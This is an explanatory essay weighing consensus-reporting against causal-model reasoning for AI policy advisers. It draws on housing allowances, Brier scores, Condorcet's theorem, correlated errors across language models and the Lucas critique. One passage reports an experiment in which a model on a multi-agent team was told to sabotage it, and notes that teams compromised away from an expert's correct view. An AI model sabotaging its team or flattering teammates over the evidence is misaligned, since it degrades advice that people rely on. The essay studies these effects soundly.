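# Should AI Policy Advisers Report the Consensus or Commit to a Causal Model?

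## What the choice is and how advice is scored

Policy advisers tell a government, or a citizen judging one, what the options are and what each would probably do. Economists, civil servants and research institutes have long given this advice, and people now also put policy questions to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An adviser, human or machine, can report what most experts think (a consensus answer), or reason from one account of cause and effect and accept its conclusions. The adviser can also reason from several such accounts and show how much the answer depends on which one is right.

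A housing allowance is a regular payment that helps low-income tenants pay their rent. If a government makes the allowance more generous, will rents go up?

An adviser who reports opinion would find the research split. Eerola, Lyytikäinen and colleagues (2022), in *The Incidence of Housing Allowances*, list four studies from 2006 to 2013 in which landlords captured more than half of the allowance, though two members of the 2022 team tried and failed to replicate one of them. Two later studies found smaller effects that still mattered. Another, *The curious incidence of rent subsidies* (2019), looked at a British cut in entitlements for about a million households and found that tenants bore some 90% of it in the short run, so landlords' rents hardly moved. The consensus answer would be roughly that landlords probably capture some of the allowance, but experts disagree about how much and the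 newer estimates are lower.

An adviser who reasons from a mechanism would start with supply. The Public Policy Institute's *Do housing allowances increase rents?* (2025) gives the textbook argument. An allowance raises what tenants can pay. If supply is very rigid, tenants compete for the same flats and nearly all of the extra money ends up in rents. For a city where nobody can build, the adviser would therefore say firmly that an allowance increases rents.

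A 2015 reform in Finland provided something close to a test. It replaced a ceiling on rent per square metre with a ceiling on total rent, which made the allowance far more generous for very small flats. Eerola and colleagues compared flats of 15 to 25 square metres with flats of 35 to 45 in the same areas. The monthly allowance rose by about 70 euros more in the small flats, but their rents rose by only about one cent more for each extra euro of allowance in the preferred estimate, with a standard error of 2.6 cents. The comparison would miss a rent increase that affected both sizes equally. Even so, the result fits poorly with the firm yes, and not very well with "somewhat" either.

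The textbook argument leaves out that rents rise only if tenants use the money to bid for housing, which the Finnish recipients mostly did not do. They were no more likely to move into small flats or to stay in them, perhaps because moving is costly and many people draw the allowance only for a short time. In a later paper on the same reform, Eerola, Lyytikäinen and colleagues conclude that rent subsidies can work even where supply is tight, provided that recipients do not change their housing choices in response. Supply still has some effect. *Housing Vouchers and the Price of Rental Housing* (Eriksen and Ross, 2015) found that extra vouchers in the United States had no effect on rents overall, but that the largest increases came in cities with inelastic supply, for homes near the highest rent a voucher would cover.

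### A report, a probability and a recommendation

Someone who asks whether rents will rise may want to know what experts believe, how likely the rise is, or whether to go ahead with the allowance. An adviser can get one of these questions right and another wrong.

A report of opinion is a claim about what experts think. The Clark Center, at the University of Chicago's business school, regularly polls over 80 economists on policy statements through its *US Economic Experts Panel* and a European counterpart, and publishes the answers. Panellists may answer that they are uncertain, and many do, according to the Clark Center's *Rent Controls and One-armed Economists*. But opinion was mostly settled against the Biden administration's proposal to cap rent rises by corporate landlords at 5% a year.

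The wording of the question shapes what a poll can show. Chicago Booth's *Can Washington Tame Home Prices?* describes a 2026 poll in which the centre asked its US panel whether two measures from President Trump, a bar on big investors buying single-family homes and a 200-billion-dollar purchase of mortgage bonds, would make homeownership "substantially" more affordable. The centre reserves that word for effects large enough to matter for the behaviour involved, so an economist who expects a small improvement has to disagree.

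The share of experts who agree with a claim is also different from the probability that the claim is true. If every member of a panel thinks an allowance is 70% likely to raise rents, and the poll offers only "agree" and "disagree", all of them will agree and the report will show 100% agreement. A probability is a claim about the world, such as a 30% chance that landlords will capture more than a quarter of the extra allowance within three years.

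A recommendation needs values as well. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made the classic case for keeping the recommendation separate from the probability in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), a reply to Richard Rudner, who held that scientists cannot avoid value judgements. Rudner argued that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Jeffrey started from the same premise. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no live virus. The result might justify enough confidence to inoculate a pet monkey but not a child. A single verdict on whether the batch is safe would therefore fail either the vet or the physician. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should give both of them the same probability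 and let each decide.

In another of Jeffrey's examples, a skater thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break, and that a soaking would be as bad as an afternoon's skating would be good. Weighted by those odds, trying the ice scores 4 − 1 = 3, against 0 for staying on the bank, so the skater should go. If the soaking were five times as bad, trying would score 4 − 5 = −1, and the advice would change even though the probability had not. Similarly, a minister who has no other means of helping tenants may accept a 30% risk that a good part of the money goes to landlords, while a colleague who could spend the same money on building homes may not.

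Rudner had already objected that a scientist who announces a probability of 30% is accepting a hypothesis, that 30% is the right degree of confidence. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not "accept" hypotheses of that sort either, and conceded that such difficulties might defeat the whole view. The reply is not very satisfying, since an adviser who reports a probability has plainly committed to something. Even so, a policy adviser can state a probability without knowing what the client cares about, but has to know this to recommend anything.

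### Seeing and doing

A probability estimated from past data may not hold after a policy changes conditions. In *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020) argue that to choose an action, a policymaker with a team of experts needs "more than probabilities", namely causal models.

A causal model is a set of variables and equations that describe how they affect one another. Some variables take their values from outside the model, and the equations determine the rest. An intervention is an outside action that sets a variable to a chosen value. To work out its effect, we replace that variable's equation with the chosen value, leave the other equations unchanged, and solve the model again.

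The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The knob and the gas connection determine the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. Someone who sees a high flame can infer that the knob is on high. If they instead make a high flame with kerosene and a match, the meat will cook just as well, but they can't infer anything about the knob from the flame.

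Housing allowances present the same problem. Under the Finnish rules, a tenant with little or no income gets 80% of the rent, up to a ceiling. Suppose there is no ceiling, and rents are 500 euros in one town and 700 in another only because the second is closer to jobs. The allowances are then 400 and 560 euros. Across the two towns, each extra euro of allowance goes with an extra 1.25 euros of rent, and anyone who sees an allowance of 560 euros can predict a rent of 700 without error. But if the government instead paid 560 euros to tenants in the cheaper town, the allowance there would no longer follow the 80% rule. Rent in this model depends only on location, so it would stay at 500 euros rather than rise to the 700 predicted from the allowance.

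A rival model, in which allowances raise rents by leading tenants to bid more, could fit the same two towns and predict a higher figure. The correlation is consistent with both models, so it cannot show which is right. Randomised trials can, because chance decides who gets the treatment, in place of the usual reasons. The Finnish reform came close to a randomised trial because the allowances changed as a result of a new law, not a change in rents.

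The textbook argument about supply is also a causal model, and writing it out shows where it went wrong. In a simplified version, let *d* be the number of euros that tenants add to their housing bids per euro of allowance, and *s* the share of those extra bids that goes into higher rents instead of new homes. Rents then rise by *d* × *s* per euro of allowance. If supply is rigid, *s* is close to 1. But an adviser who answers with a firm yes also assumes, without saying so, that *d* is close to 1. In Finland *d* seems to have been near 0, in which case rents would have risen little whatever the value of *s*.

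An adviser can also correctly identify a cause whose removal would not change the outcome. In an example that Alrajeh and colleagues use, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it. Stopping only her throw would not have saved the bottle, because Billy's rock was on its way. An intervention to save it would have to stop both throws. Likewise, if strict planning rules and a shortage of builders would each be enough to keep rents high, relaxing the planning rules alone will not lower rents, even if those rules are the cause.

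### Scoring the probabilities

Once an adviser states probabilities, anyone can compare them with what happens. *Calibration* is how well the two match. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) repeats the usual definition, in which a judge is perfectly calibrated if events the judge gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

If 60% of policy questions of some type come out yes, an adviser who says 60% every time is perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone. Useful advice also needs *resolution*, the degree to which an adviser's probabilities separate what happens from what doesn't.

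The *Brier score* takes account of both. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with a yes counted as 1 and a no as 0. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) notes that the score is strictly proper, which means that an adviser who states anything other than their real probability gets a worse score on average. This makes such scores candidates for a reward in training AI models.

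In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Computing reliability and resolution starts with grouping the questions by the probability the adviser gave. Reliability is the squared gap between that probability and the share of the group that came out yes, averaged over all the questions. Despite the name, it measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution is the squared gap between the group's share of yes answers and the overall share, averaged in the same way. Uncertainty is the overall share of yes answers times the overall share of no answers. It depends only on the questions, so the adviser cannot change it. It also equals the score of somebody who always gives the overall share of yes answers as their probability, so an adviser improves on that score only if resolution exceeds reliability.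 *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends this decomposition to strictly proper scores in general.

Now give four advisers the same 100 yes-or-no policy questions, of which 60 come out yes.

| Adviser | Stated probabilities | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on every question | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
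| B | 90% on 50 questions (45 come out yes), 30% on the other 50 (15 come out yes) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| C | Sorts the questions as B does, but says 100% and 0% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| D | 100% on 50 questions picked at random (30 come out yes, on average), 0% on the other 50 (30 come out yes) | 0.26 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

B's gap is 0.1 on 45 questions, 0.9 on 5, 0.7 on 15 and 0.3 on 35. The squared gaps add up to 15 across the 100 questions, so B's score is their average, 0.15.

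A is calibrated but uninformative, and a language model that gave the same hedged answer to every policy question could do no better. C is overconfident but still beats A, because C can distinguish more likely outcomes from less likely ones. D sounds exactly like C, so a client could not tell from their tone which of them had any knowledge, even though C scores 0.20 and D scores 0.50.

But C's lead over A is fragile. For an adviser who only ever says 100% or 0%, the Brier score is the share of wrong answers, so such an adviser beats A only if wrong on fewer than 24 questions in 100. Suppose C sorted a little less well, so that 40 of the 50 confident yeses and 20 of the 50 confident noes came out yes. C would then be wrong 30 times, score 0.30 and lose to A. Reporting the same sorting honestly, as 80% and 40%, would score 0.20 and beat A. The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic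 score, another proper rule, gives an infinite penalty when something happens that the adviser had called impossible. Under that rule C falls below A and ties with D. No scoring rule can settle whether one confident mistake should count that much, because that depends partly on the stakes.

People who know something about a question can still score worse than an adviser who knows nothing. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged how likely it was that white blood cells in images were cancerous. Half of the cells were cancerous. One of the three groups began with about 70% of its judgments on the right side of 50%, a resolution of 0.058 and a reliability of 0.063. With uncertainty at 0.25, those averages imply a Brier score of about 0.255. That is slightly worse than answering 50% for every image, because the group's overconfidence cancelled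 the benefit of what it had learned about cells.

The group then practised alongside an AI model that was right 94% of the time but gave probabilities too cautious for its accuracy. In a later test without the model, the group's reliability had improved to 0.041. Another group saw the same model with its probabilities corrected to match its accuracy, and that group's calibration did not improve. So the best-calibrated adviser may not be the one who leaves listeners best calibrated, though judging cells is very different from judging policies and the result is only a hint.

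Another reason policy questions are harder to score than cells is that anyone can look up what rents were after a reform, but not what they would have been without it. Until someone estimates the difference, through a trial or a comparison like the Finnish one, there is no outcome to compare with the adviser's probability. If no government adopts the policy, there may never be one. The answer to "Will landlords capture more than a quarter of the extra allowance?" was no for Finland's small flats, at least relative to larger ones. "Should Finland have raised the allowance?" has no such outcome, because people who accept every number in the study may still want different things for tenants and taxpayers.

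## The case for reporting the consensus

The best-known argument for following a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. If advisers answer independently and each is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 100% as the number of advisers grows.

If three advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. All three are right on 34.3% of questions (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and exactly two are right on another 44.1% (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3). With nine advisers, the majority is right about 90% of the time. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives a figure of 93.8% for 14 advisers if a coin toss settles ties.

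People who favour consensus answers rely mainly on this argument. An adviser who adopts one expert's account of cause and effect is right 70% of the time, as often as that expert, while one who reports the majority view is right 94% of the time without needing to know which experts are good. Averaging numerical estimates helps in a similar way. If one economist puts the effect on rents too high and another puts it too low, their errors partly cancel in the average.

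The theorem holds only under three conditions. First, the question must have a correct answer, which rules out recommendations that depend on values. Second, the advisers must be better than chance on that question. If each of the 14 is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right about 23% of the time, and a larger panel's majority is right even less often. A profession with a good general record can still be worse than chance on a particular question, and readers can't detect this from a vote count, because advisers who are each right 40% of the time tend to split by the same margins as advisers who are each right 60% of the time. Third, the advisers must err independently, which members of real panels mostly don't.

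### When an equal disagrees

Even one dissenter may be a reason to move towards the middle. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends splitting a restaurant bill. One works out in their head that each share is $43, another gets $45, and both feel equally sure. Over years of dinners the two have been right equally often when they disagreed. Christensen thinks the first friend should now give the two figures roughly equal credence.

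Forecasting is closer to policy advice. Two meteorologists study the same data, know the same models and have equally good Brier scores, but one arrives at a 55% chance of rain and the other at 45%. Christensen argues that each should move towards the other unless there is a special reason to trust one of them more. The stakes are higher when two doctors disagree. Suppose one gives a 65% probability to a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other gives it 35%. The first doctor can hardly call the colleague's reading of the evidence equally reasonable and then order the treatment anyway.

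*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) argues for the equal weight view, that people should give the judgement of anyone they count as an equal the same weight as their own. Its main example is a policy question, whether the death penalty significantly deterred crime in Texas in the 1980s. The argument is that people who give their own judgement more weight can conclude that they are better than their equals without any evidence. Suppose two analysts with equal records disagree on ten questions and never learn the answers. An analyst who thinks each time that their own answer is 70% likely to be right will expect to have been right in about seven of the ten disputes. They will conclude that they are the better analyst, even though they have learned only that the two of them disagree.

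Some philosophers would keep their own opinion when others disagree. Richard Foley, whom Christensen quotes, argues that when someone's opinion conflicts with mine, that person becomes unreliable from my point of view. This argument faces the problem of the ten questions. A better reply is that the equal weight view discards evidence. If the bill comes to $43 a head, the arithmetic supports the friend who got $43, and a rule that treats both friends alike ignores it. That seems right about what the evidence supports, but it is hard to act on, because the friend who got $45 feels just as sure. A client who can't check the sums can't tell which friend is right. The reply is stronger when an adviser shows the working and someone competent checks it.

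Elga also raises the objection that the equal weight view looks spineless. On any tricky issue a person's equals hold many positions, and weighing them all equally seems to mean suspending judgement on almost everything interesting. Elga denies that the view has this result. Others try to weaken the objection by saying that most such disputes are not about facts, that people rarely share all their evidence, or that people have fewer equals among their associates than they suppose.

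A related objection is that someone with 99 equals, whose own judgement counts for one part in a hundred, might as well just take a poll. This objection is weaker against a language model that people ask about policy, since a consensus answer is roughly a poll already. But the poll is useful only if the people in it thought for themselves. Elga notes that people are tempted to skip that work and defer to everyone else. If all advisers did so, there would soon be no independent judgements left to count.

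Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that the equal weight view requires anyone who believes it to lower their confidence in it, because not everyone believes it. A model trained always to side with the weight of expert opinion faces the same problem, because experts don't agree that advisers should do that. The problem is more serious for a claim about what rationality requires than for a working rule, which only has to do better than the alternatives.

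### An adviser nobody elected

Accountability and influence, as well as accuracy, are reasons for an AI adviser to show restraint. A government economist is accountable to voters through a minister, but a language model that advises millions of people is accountable to the company that trained it. A popular model can also give the same view to everyone who asks, while a columnist has to compete with other columnists. On this argument, such an adviser should tell people the options and where informed people differ, and leave the choice to them and the politicians they elect.

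In their version of the argument, Sasahara and colleagues think it appropriate to merge several advisers' answers into one when a question has a correct answer, such as whether two drugs interact. But whether a policy is fair is typically a question of values, and a system that handles millions of queries can hide legitimate disagreement by treating such a question as settled. They add that deciding which questions have correct answers and which depend on values is a governance decision that an AI system should not make alone.

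This argument is strong when applied to values but much weaker when applied to a policy's effects. When the evidence about an effect is clear, telling citizens that it is in doubt doesn't help them govern themselves. The argument also doesn't favour consensus answers as such. A model that tells everyone "most experts support the reform" is also pushing them towards one side, and somebody had to decide who counted as an expert. The argument supports something closer to Jeffrey's advice about the polio vaccine: report the probabilities, show where people's aims differ, and let the client decide.

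### How many votes a panel is worth

Elga concedes in a footnote that a rule for many equals would have to account for how independently they reached their conclusions, but sets the matter aside. A standard formula from survey statistics accounts for this independence.

Suppose *n* advisers have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0, one adviser's mistakes carry no information about another's. If ρ is 1, they all make the same mistakes. The variance of the panel's average error is then (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n* times the variance of one adviser's error. For *m* independent advisers it would be 1/*m* times. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

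effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Nine advisers with a correlation of 0.44 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99 independent votes. Adding more advisers with the same correlation hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1 / 0.44, or about 2.3.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the 0.44 using nine language models from seven companies, which had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. In the paper's main test, the same models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The majority of the nine models was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for a simulated panel whose members had the same error rates but voted independently. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, where independence would imply about 0.02%.

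*Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) found a lower correlation among seven models answering multiple-choice questions, but the seven together were still worth fewer than three independent votes.

| Panel and task | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority or plurality right | Best single model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models, better of two answers | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
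| Kohli: nine models, pairs of sentences (main test) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli: nine models, pairs of sentences (second set) | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Nee and colleagues: seven models, multiple choice | 0.285 | 2.58 | 88.6% | 95.3% |

The formula also applies to human experts and to studies. If a shared method gave the errors of the four early studies that found landlords capturing more than half of a housing allowance a correlation of 0.5, those studies would count as 1.6 independent votes. People may be more independent than language models. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between four and six votes on the sentence tasks. But the estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, and economists who read the same journals may well be less independent than strangers labelling sentences.

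Buying models from different companies doesn't solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated link between them, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In Kohli's main test, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

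*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) examines how often two models accept the same false claim. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, both will accept 0.5% of them when their errors are independent and 5% when the errors overlap completely. The overlap therefore depends on how often each model errs as well as on the correlation between their errors. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, the share rose slightly. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

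The average correlation can also mislead, because it describes pairs of advisers, and a vote fails when many advisers are wrong together. Sasahara and colleagues construct a panel of three advisers, each right 70% of the time, whose errors have a correlation of about 0.52. The majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more often than if the advisers were independent. Real panels of language models tend to fail together more often than their pairwise correlations predict. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on the same 17. That is 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the share that the pairwise correlations predicted, so no vote among those models could have been right more than 94.8% of the time.

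### When pooling helps

Pooling answers works best when the wrong ones differ from each other. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model write 12 solutions to each problem, then chose among them in two ways: by the model's own most common answer, and by the answer favoured by a panel of four models from different companies, each of which had solved the problem separately. On 30 problems from a hard American mathematics competition, the panel's choice was right on 17 (56.7%) and the single model's on 11 (36.7%). The sample is small, but the panel picked a correct solution every time the 12 included one.

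A competition problem has many possible wrong answers, and models that get it wrong rarely give the same one. But on a set of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, the whole panel gave the same wrong answer 14.3% of the time. "Will rents rise?" has only two possible answers, or three with "no change", so advisers who get it wrong will usually give the same wrong answer. Pooling is therefore poorly suited to policy questions phrased this way. Asking how much rents will rise would at least allow the wrong answers to differ.

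Weighting the votes can also improve accuracy. Nee and colleagues weighted each model by its record on other questions, and accuracy rose from 88.6% for the unweighted vote to 96.2%, just above the best single model. Each weight was roughly the logarithm of the model's odds of being right. By that rule, an adviser who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.9 and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so the more accurate adviser can outvote three of the less accurate ones but not four.

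Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tried something similar with forecasts. Fifteen models, working without internet search, gave probabilities for 94 questions from a play-money prediction market, all resolved after the models' training ended. Their simple average had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. Weights learned from older questions brought the score down to 0.241, only 0.009 better than always answering 50%. The weights tended to favour models whose errors were unlike the others', whether or not those models were accurate. Nine of the fifteen got negative weights, so a high probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

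Douven's human traders, whose market price is also a kind of consensus, did far better. On a larger set of 208 questions, the market price in August 2025, when the most recent models finished training, scored 0.132, while the average of the models scored 0.266 (lower is better). Traders with some relevant knowledge choose which questions to bet on, see what others think and revise. The difference in scores is good evidence for consensus when people bring separate information to it, and it shows that a plain average of similar models can offer little.

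Letting the models talk to each other is no substitute. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four models a classic exercise, ranking 15 items by their usefulness to a crew that has crash-landed on the moon. One member of each team had NASA's ranking and the reasons for it. Even when the others knew who the expert was, the team's errors were on average 82% larger than the expert's. In one transcript, the expert explained that a portable heater belonged low on the list because the crew was on the sunlit side and spacesuits control temperature. A teammate then proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse, and so did larger teams.

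The moon exercise used small, older models. Teams of stronger models also fell short on exam questions, by 8% to 38%, but that was compared with always picking a member who had the right answer, which nobody can do in practice. The teams at least matched their average member. They also held up well when one member was told to sabotage them, probably because their tendency to compromise reduced the saboteur's influence as it had the expert's. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable causes this tendency, but they did not compare models with and without such training.

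These comparisons are somewhat unfair to consensus, because the best member is known only after the answers are marked. A ministry that has nine models and no idea which is best can pick one at random or take a vote. In Kohli's main test, a random pick would have been right 67.5% of the time, and the vote was right 72% of the time. In Nee and colleagues' test, the figures were about 79% for a random pick and 88.6% for the vote. So a vote is better than a random pick, though usually worse than an informed choice. The case for consensus is therefore strongest where nobody has a track record worth trusting, which is common in policy because outcomes are slow to arrive and hard to score.

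### What to make of a split

A panel of several advisers will usually disagree, even when nothing has gone wrong. Sasahara and colleagues count a panel as visibly split if each side gets at least two votes. With 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time, but the panel is split about 95% of the time. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, but the panel is still split on 61% of questions.

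Suppose each adviser on a panel of *K* is right with probability *p* and wrong with probability *q*. As the panel grows, the chance of near-unanimity shrinks towards zero roughly as *p* to the power *K*, and the chance of a wrong majority roughly as √(4*pq*) to the power *K*. The two rates are equal when *p*² = 4*pq*, which means *p* = 4/5. Below 80% accuracy, a large enough panel is more likely to look divided than to have a correct majority. This first happens with 14 advisers at 70% accuracy and with six at 60%, but it never happens at 80% or above.

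A split by itself is therefore weak evidence that the panel has failed, but its size matters. If independent advisers are each right with probability *p* and wrong with probability *q*, the odds that the majority is right are *p*/*q* raised to the power of the vote margin. After an 8–6 vote among advisers who are right 70% of the time, the odds are (7/3)², and the majority is right 84.5% of the time. A panel of only two such advisers who agree would justify the same confidence. After a 10–4 vote, the most likely result for the 14-member panel, the figure is 99.4%. Users are right to become more doubtful after an 8–6 vote, but probably not after a 10–4 vote.

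Too little dissent can be more worrying than too much. Among advisers who are right 70% of the time, about 30% should dissent on a typical question. In a simulation of 14 such advisers by Sasahara and colleagues, strongly correlated errors reduced the share of questions that split the panel from 95% to 63%. They also made all 14 advisers wrong together about once in 66 questions, up from once in 20 million. Easy questions also produce agreement, so unanimity doesn't prove that the advisers share their errors. But getting the same answer about rent control from five chatbots is weaker evidence than it seems.

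The arithmetic also assumes that mistakes in either direction do equal harm. Sasahara and colleagues recommend keeping a minority's warning visible if it points to a serious risk, even when the system gives the user one combined answer. The arithmetic doesn't apply to disagreements over values. If eight advisers would accept the cost of a housing allowance to taxpayers and six would not, the eight don't have an 84.5% chance of being right, and the user needs to hear what each group cares about.

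## The case for committing to a causal model

Votes and averages suit questions whose answers don't depend on what a panel concludes, such as whether two drugs interact. But a policy changes the system that produced the evidence. Past studies, and the expert opinions based on them, describe how people behaved under earlier policies, and people may behave differently under a new one. An accurate summary of the evidence can therefore become inaccurate once a government acts on it. An adviser who knows why people behaved as they did has a better chance of predicting what they will do next.

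### The Phillips curve

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published a study of Britain from 1861 to 1957, which found that wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. Other economists drew similar curves for prices, and the large forecasting models of the 1960s included this kind of trade-off. Taken as a set of policy options, the curve implies that a government can have permanently lower unemployment if it accepts somewhat higher inflation.

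Phelps (1967), in *Phillips Curves, Expectations of Inflation and Optimal Unemployment over Time*, argued that each Phillips curve holds only for one expected rate of inflation. If people expect inflation to be one percentage point higher, it will be one point higher at every level of unemployment. Inflation matches what people expect at only one level of unemployment.

Friedman (1968), in *The Role of Monetary Policy*, called this level the natural rate and described what happens when a central bank tries to keep unemployment below it. The bank creates more money, and spending rises. Prices go up faster than wages, so real wages fall and firms hire more workers. Workers take the jobs because they still judge the wages by the old prices. Once they notice that prices have risen, they ask for higher wages, real wages recover and unemployment returns to where it started. To keep unemployment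 down, the bank has to create money even faster.

A small model with invented numbers shows how much this matters:

inflation = expected inflation − 0.5 × (unemployment − 5)

In this example, the natural rate of unemployment is 5%, inflation starts at 2%, and people expect each year's inflation to equal the previous year's. The government holds unemployment at 3%, which pushes inflation one point above what people expect. Inflation is therefore 3% in the first year, 4% in the second and 5% in the third, because expectations rise with it. An adviser who treats the Phillips curve as fixed would keep expected inflation at 2% and predict 3% inflation every year, which many voters would accept in return for the jobs.

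| Year | Fixed curve | Curve shifts by half of past changes in inflation | Curve shifts by the full amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 3% | 3.5% | 4% |
| 3 | 3% | 3.75% | 5% |
| 4 | 3% | 3.88% | 6% |
| 5 | 3% | 3.94% | 7% |

With a half shift, inflation levels off at 4% and the trade-off remains, but on worse terms. Phelps allowed for this possibility in a footnote. With a full shift, there is no lasting trade-off, and inflation keeps rising as long as the government holds unemployment at 3%.

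If unemployment returned to 5% after year five, inflation would stay at 7%, because people would expect 7%. Getting inflation back to 2% would take, for example, five years of 7% unemployment. Phelps therefore saw a choice between more jobs now and lower inflation later. The right choice depends on how much weight society gives the future, so the client has to make that decision even if the adviser's model is correct.

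Friedman pointed to Brazil, where the government brought inflation down to about 45% a year after people had come to expect more than 75%. Unemployment rose sharply at first, because wages were still rising at a pace that suited the old inflation. If the Phillips curve were fixed, unemployment should have been very low at 45% inflation.

Events in the United States broadly supported Friedman's view. According to Humphrey (1986), a relationship that had looked stable for a hundred years started to break down when policymakers tried to exploit it. Cochrane (2018), in *Friedman 1968 at 50*, notes that inflation rose first, until about 1970, and that high inflation and high unemployment then occurred together. Hall and Sargent (2017), in *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address*, write that economists first estimated a smaller shift than Friedman had, and that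 the experience of the 1970s helped persuade them that he was right.

Oil prices also jumped in the 1970s, so the decade was not a clean test. *The historical place of the 'Friedman-Phelps' expectations critique* argues that the point about expectations was much older and that economists discussed it routinely by the late 1960s, so this was not simply a case of two dissenters defeating a consensus. A good report of expert opinion in 1967 might well have included the point, but it would probably have got the size of the shift wrong. That size determines whether inflation settles at 4% or passes 7% and keeps rising.

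### Estimates that expire

More careful measurement would not have revealed the right size, for a reason Lucas (1976) made famous in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. Suppose that under the old policy inflation tended to return to 2%, with half of any excess fading each year. Sensible people would then expect half of last year's excess to remain. An economist who fitted the curve to those years would correctly find that it shifted by half of the previous year's excess, and would predict the figures in the middle column of the table. But that fraction depends on the old policy. Once the government keeps inflation up, the excess stops fading, people stop expecting it to fade, and the shift approaches the full excess.

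In Lucas's own model, sellers see the price of their own product but not the general price level, so they can mistake general inflation for higher demand and produce more. They don't make this mistake when everyone expects the inflation, so expected inflation has no effect on output. Yet an economist who applied the usual method to data from this model would find a false long-run trade-off between inflation and output. Its size would be proportional to 1 − ρ, where ρ is the share of a change in inflation that carries over into the next period, so it would disappear only if ρ were 1.

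Economists had by then used most of the major forecasting models to test the claim that permanent inflation leaves average unemployment unchanged, and Lucas reports that the results were uniformly negative. But the models shared the assumption that made the test worthless, so their consensus, like that of Kohli's nine language models, was much weaker evidence than the number of models suggests.

Lucas accepted that these models made good short-term forecasts, with their users constantly refitting the equations and adjusting them for recent errors. But good short-term forecasts are little evidence that a model can predict what a new policy would do. In the table, all three accounts give 3% for the first year, so a correct first-year forecast would not help anyone choose between them.

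The same problem affects tax policy. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how tax credits for buying machines affect investment, assuming that firms expect each change to last. A temporary credit should have a larger immediate effect, because firms hurry to buy before it ends. Lucas considered a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one. He calculated that switching it on would raise the stock of machines firms want by about 4.5 times as much as Hall and Jorgenson's method implied. A more realistic treatment of delays would probably lower that figure somewhat, but an adviser who relied on the older estimates would still greatly underestimate the credit's effect.

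Lucas's alternative was to model how people's behaviour depends on the rule the government follows, which works only if people know the rule. Lucas thought that when policy changes without any announced pattern, no existing or conceivable model could forecast the effects. His alternative may also be open to his own objection. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, credits Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon with showing this. Governments change their rules from time to time, so people also form expectations about the next change, and a model that treats each new rule as permanent omits those expectations.

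### A theorem about coping with change

Lucas argued from economic examples, while Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any agent that keeps making good decisions across a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model.

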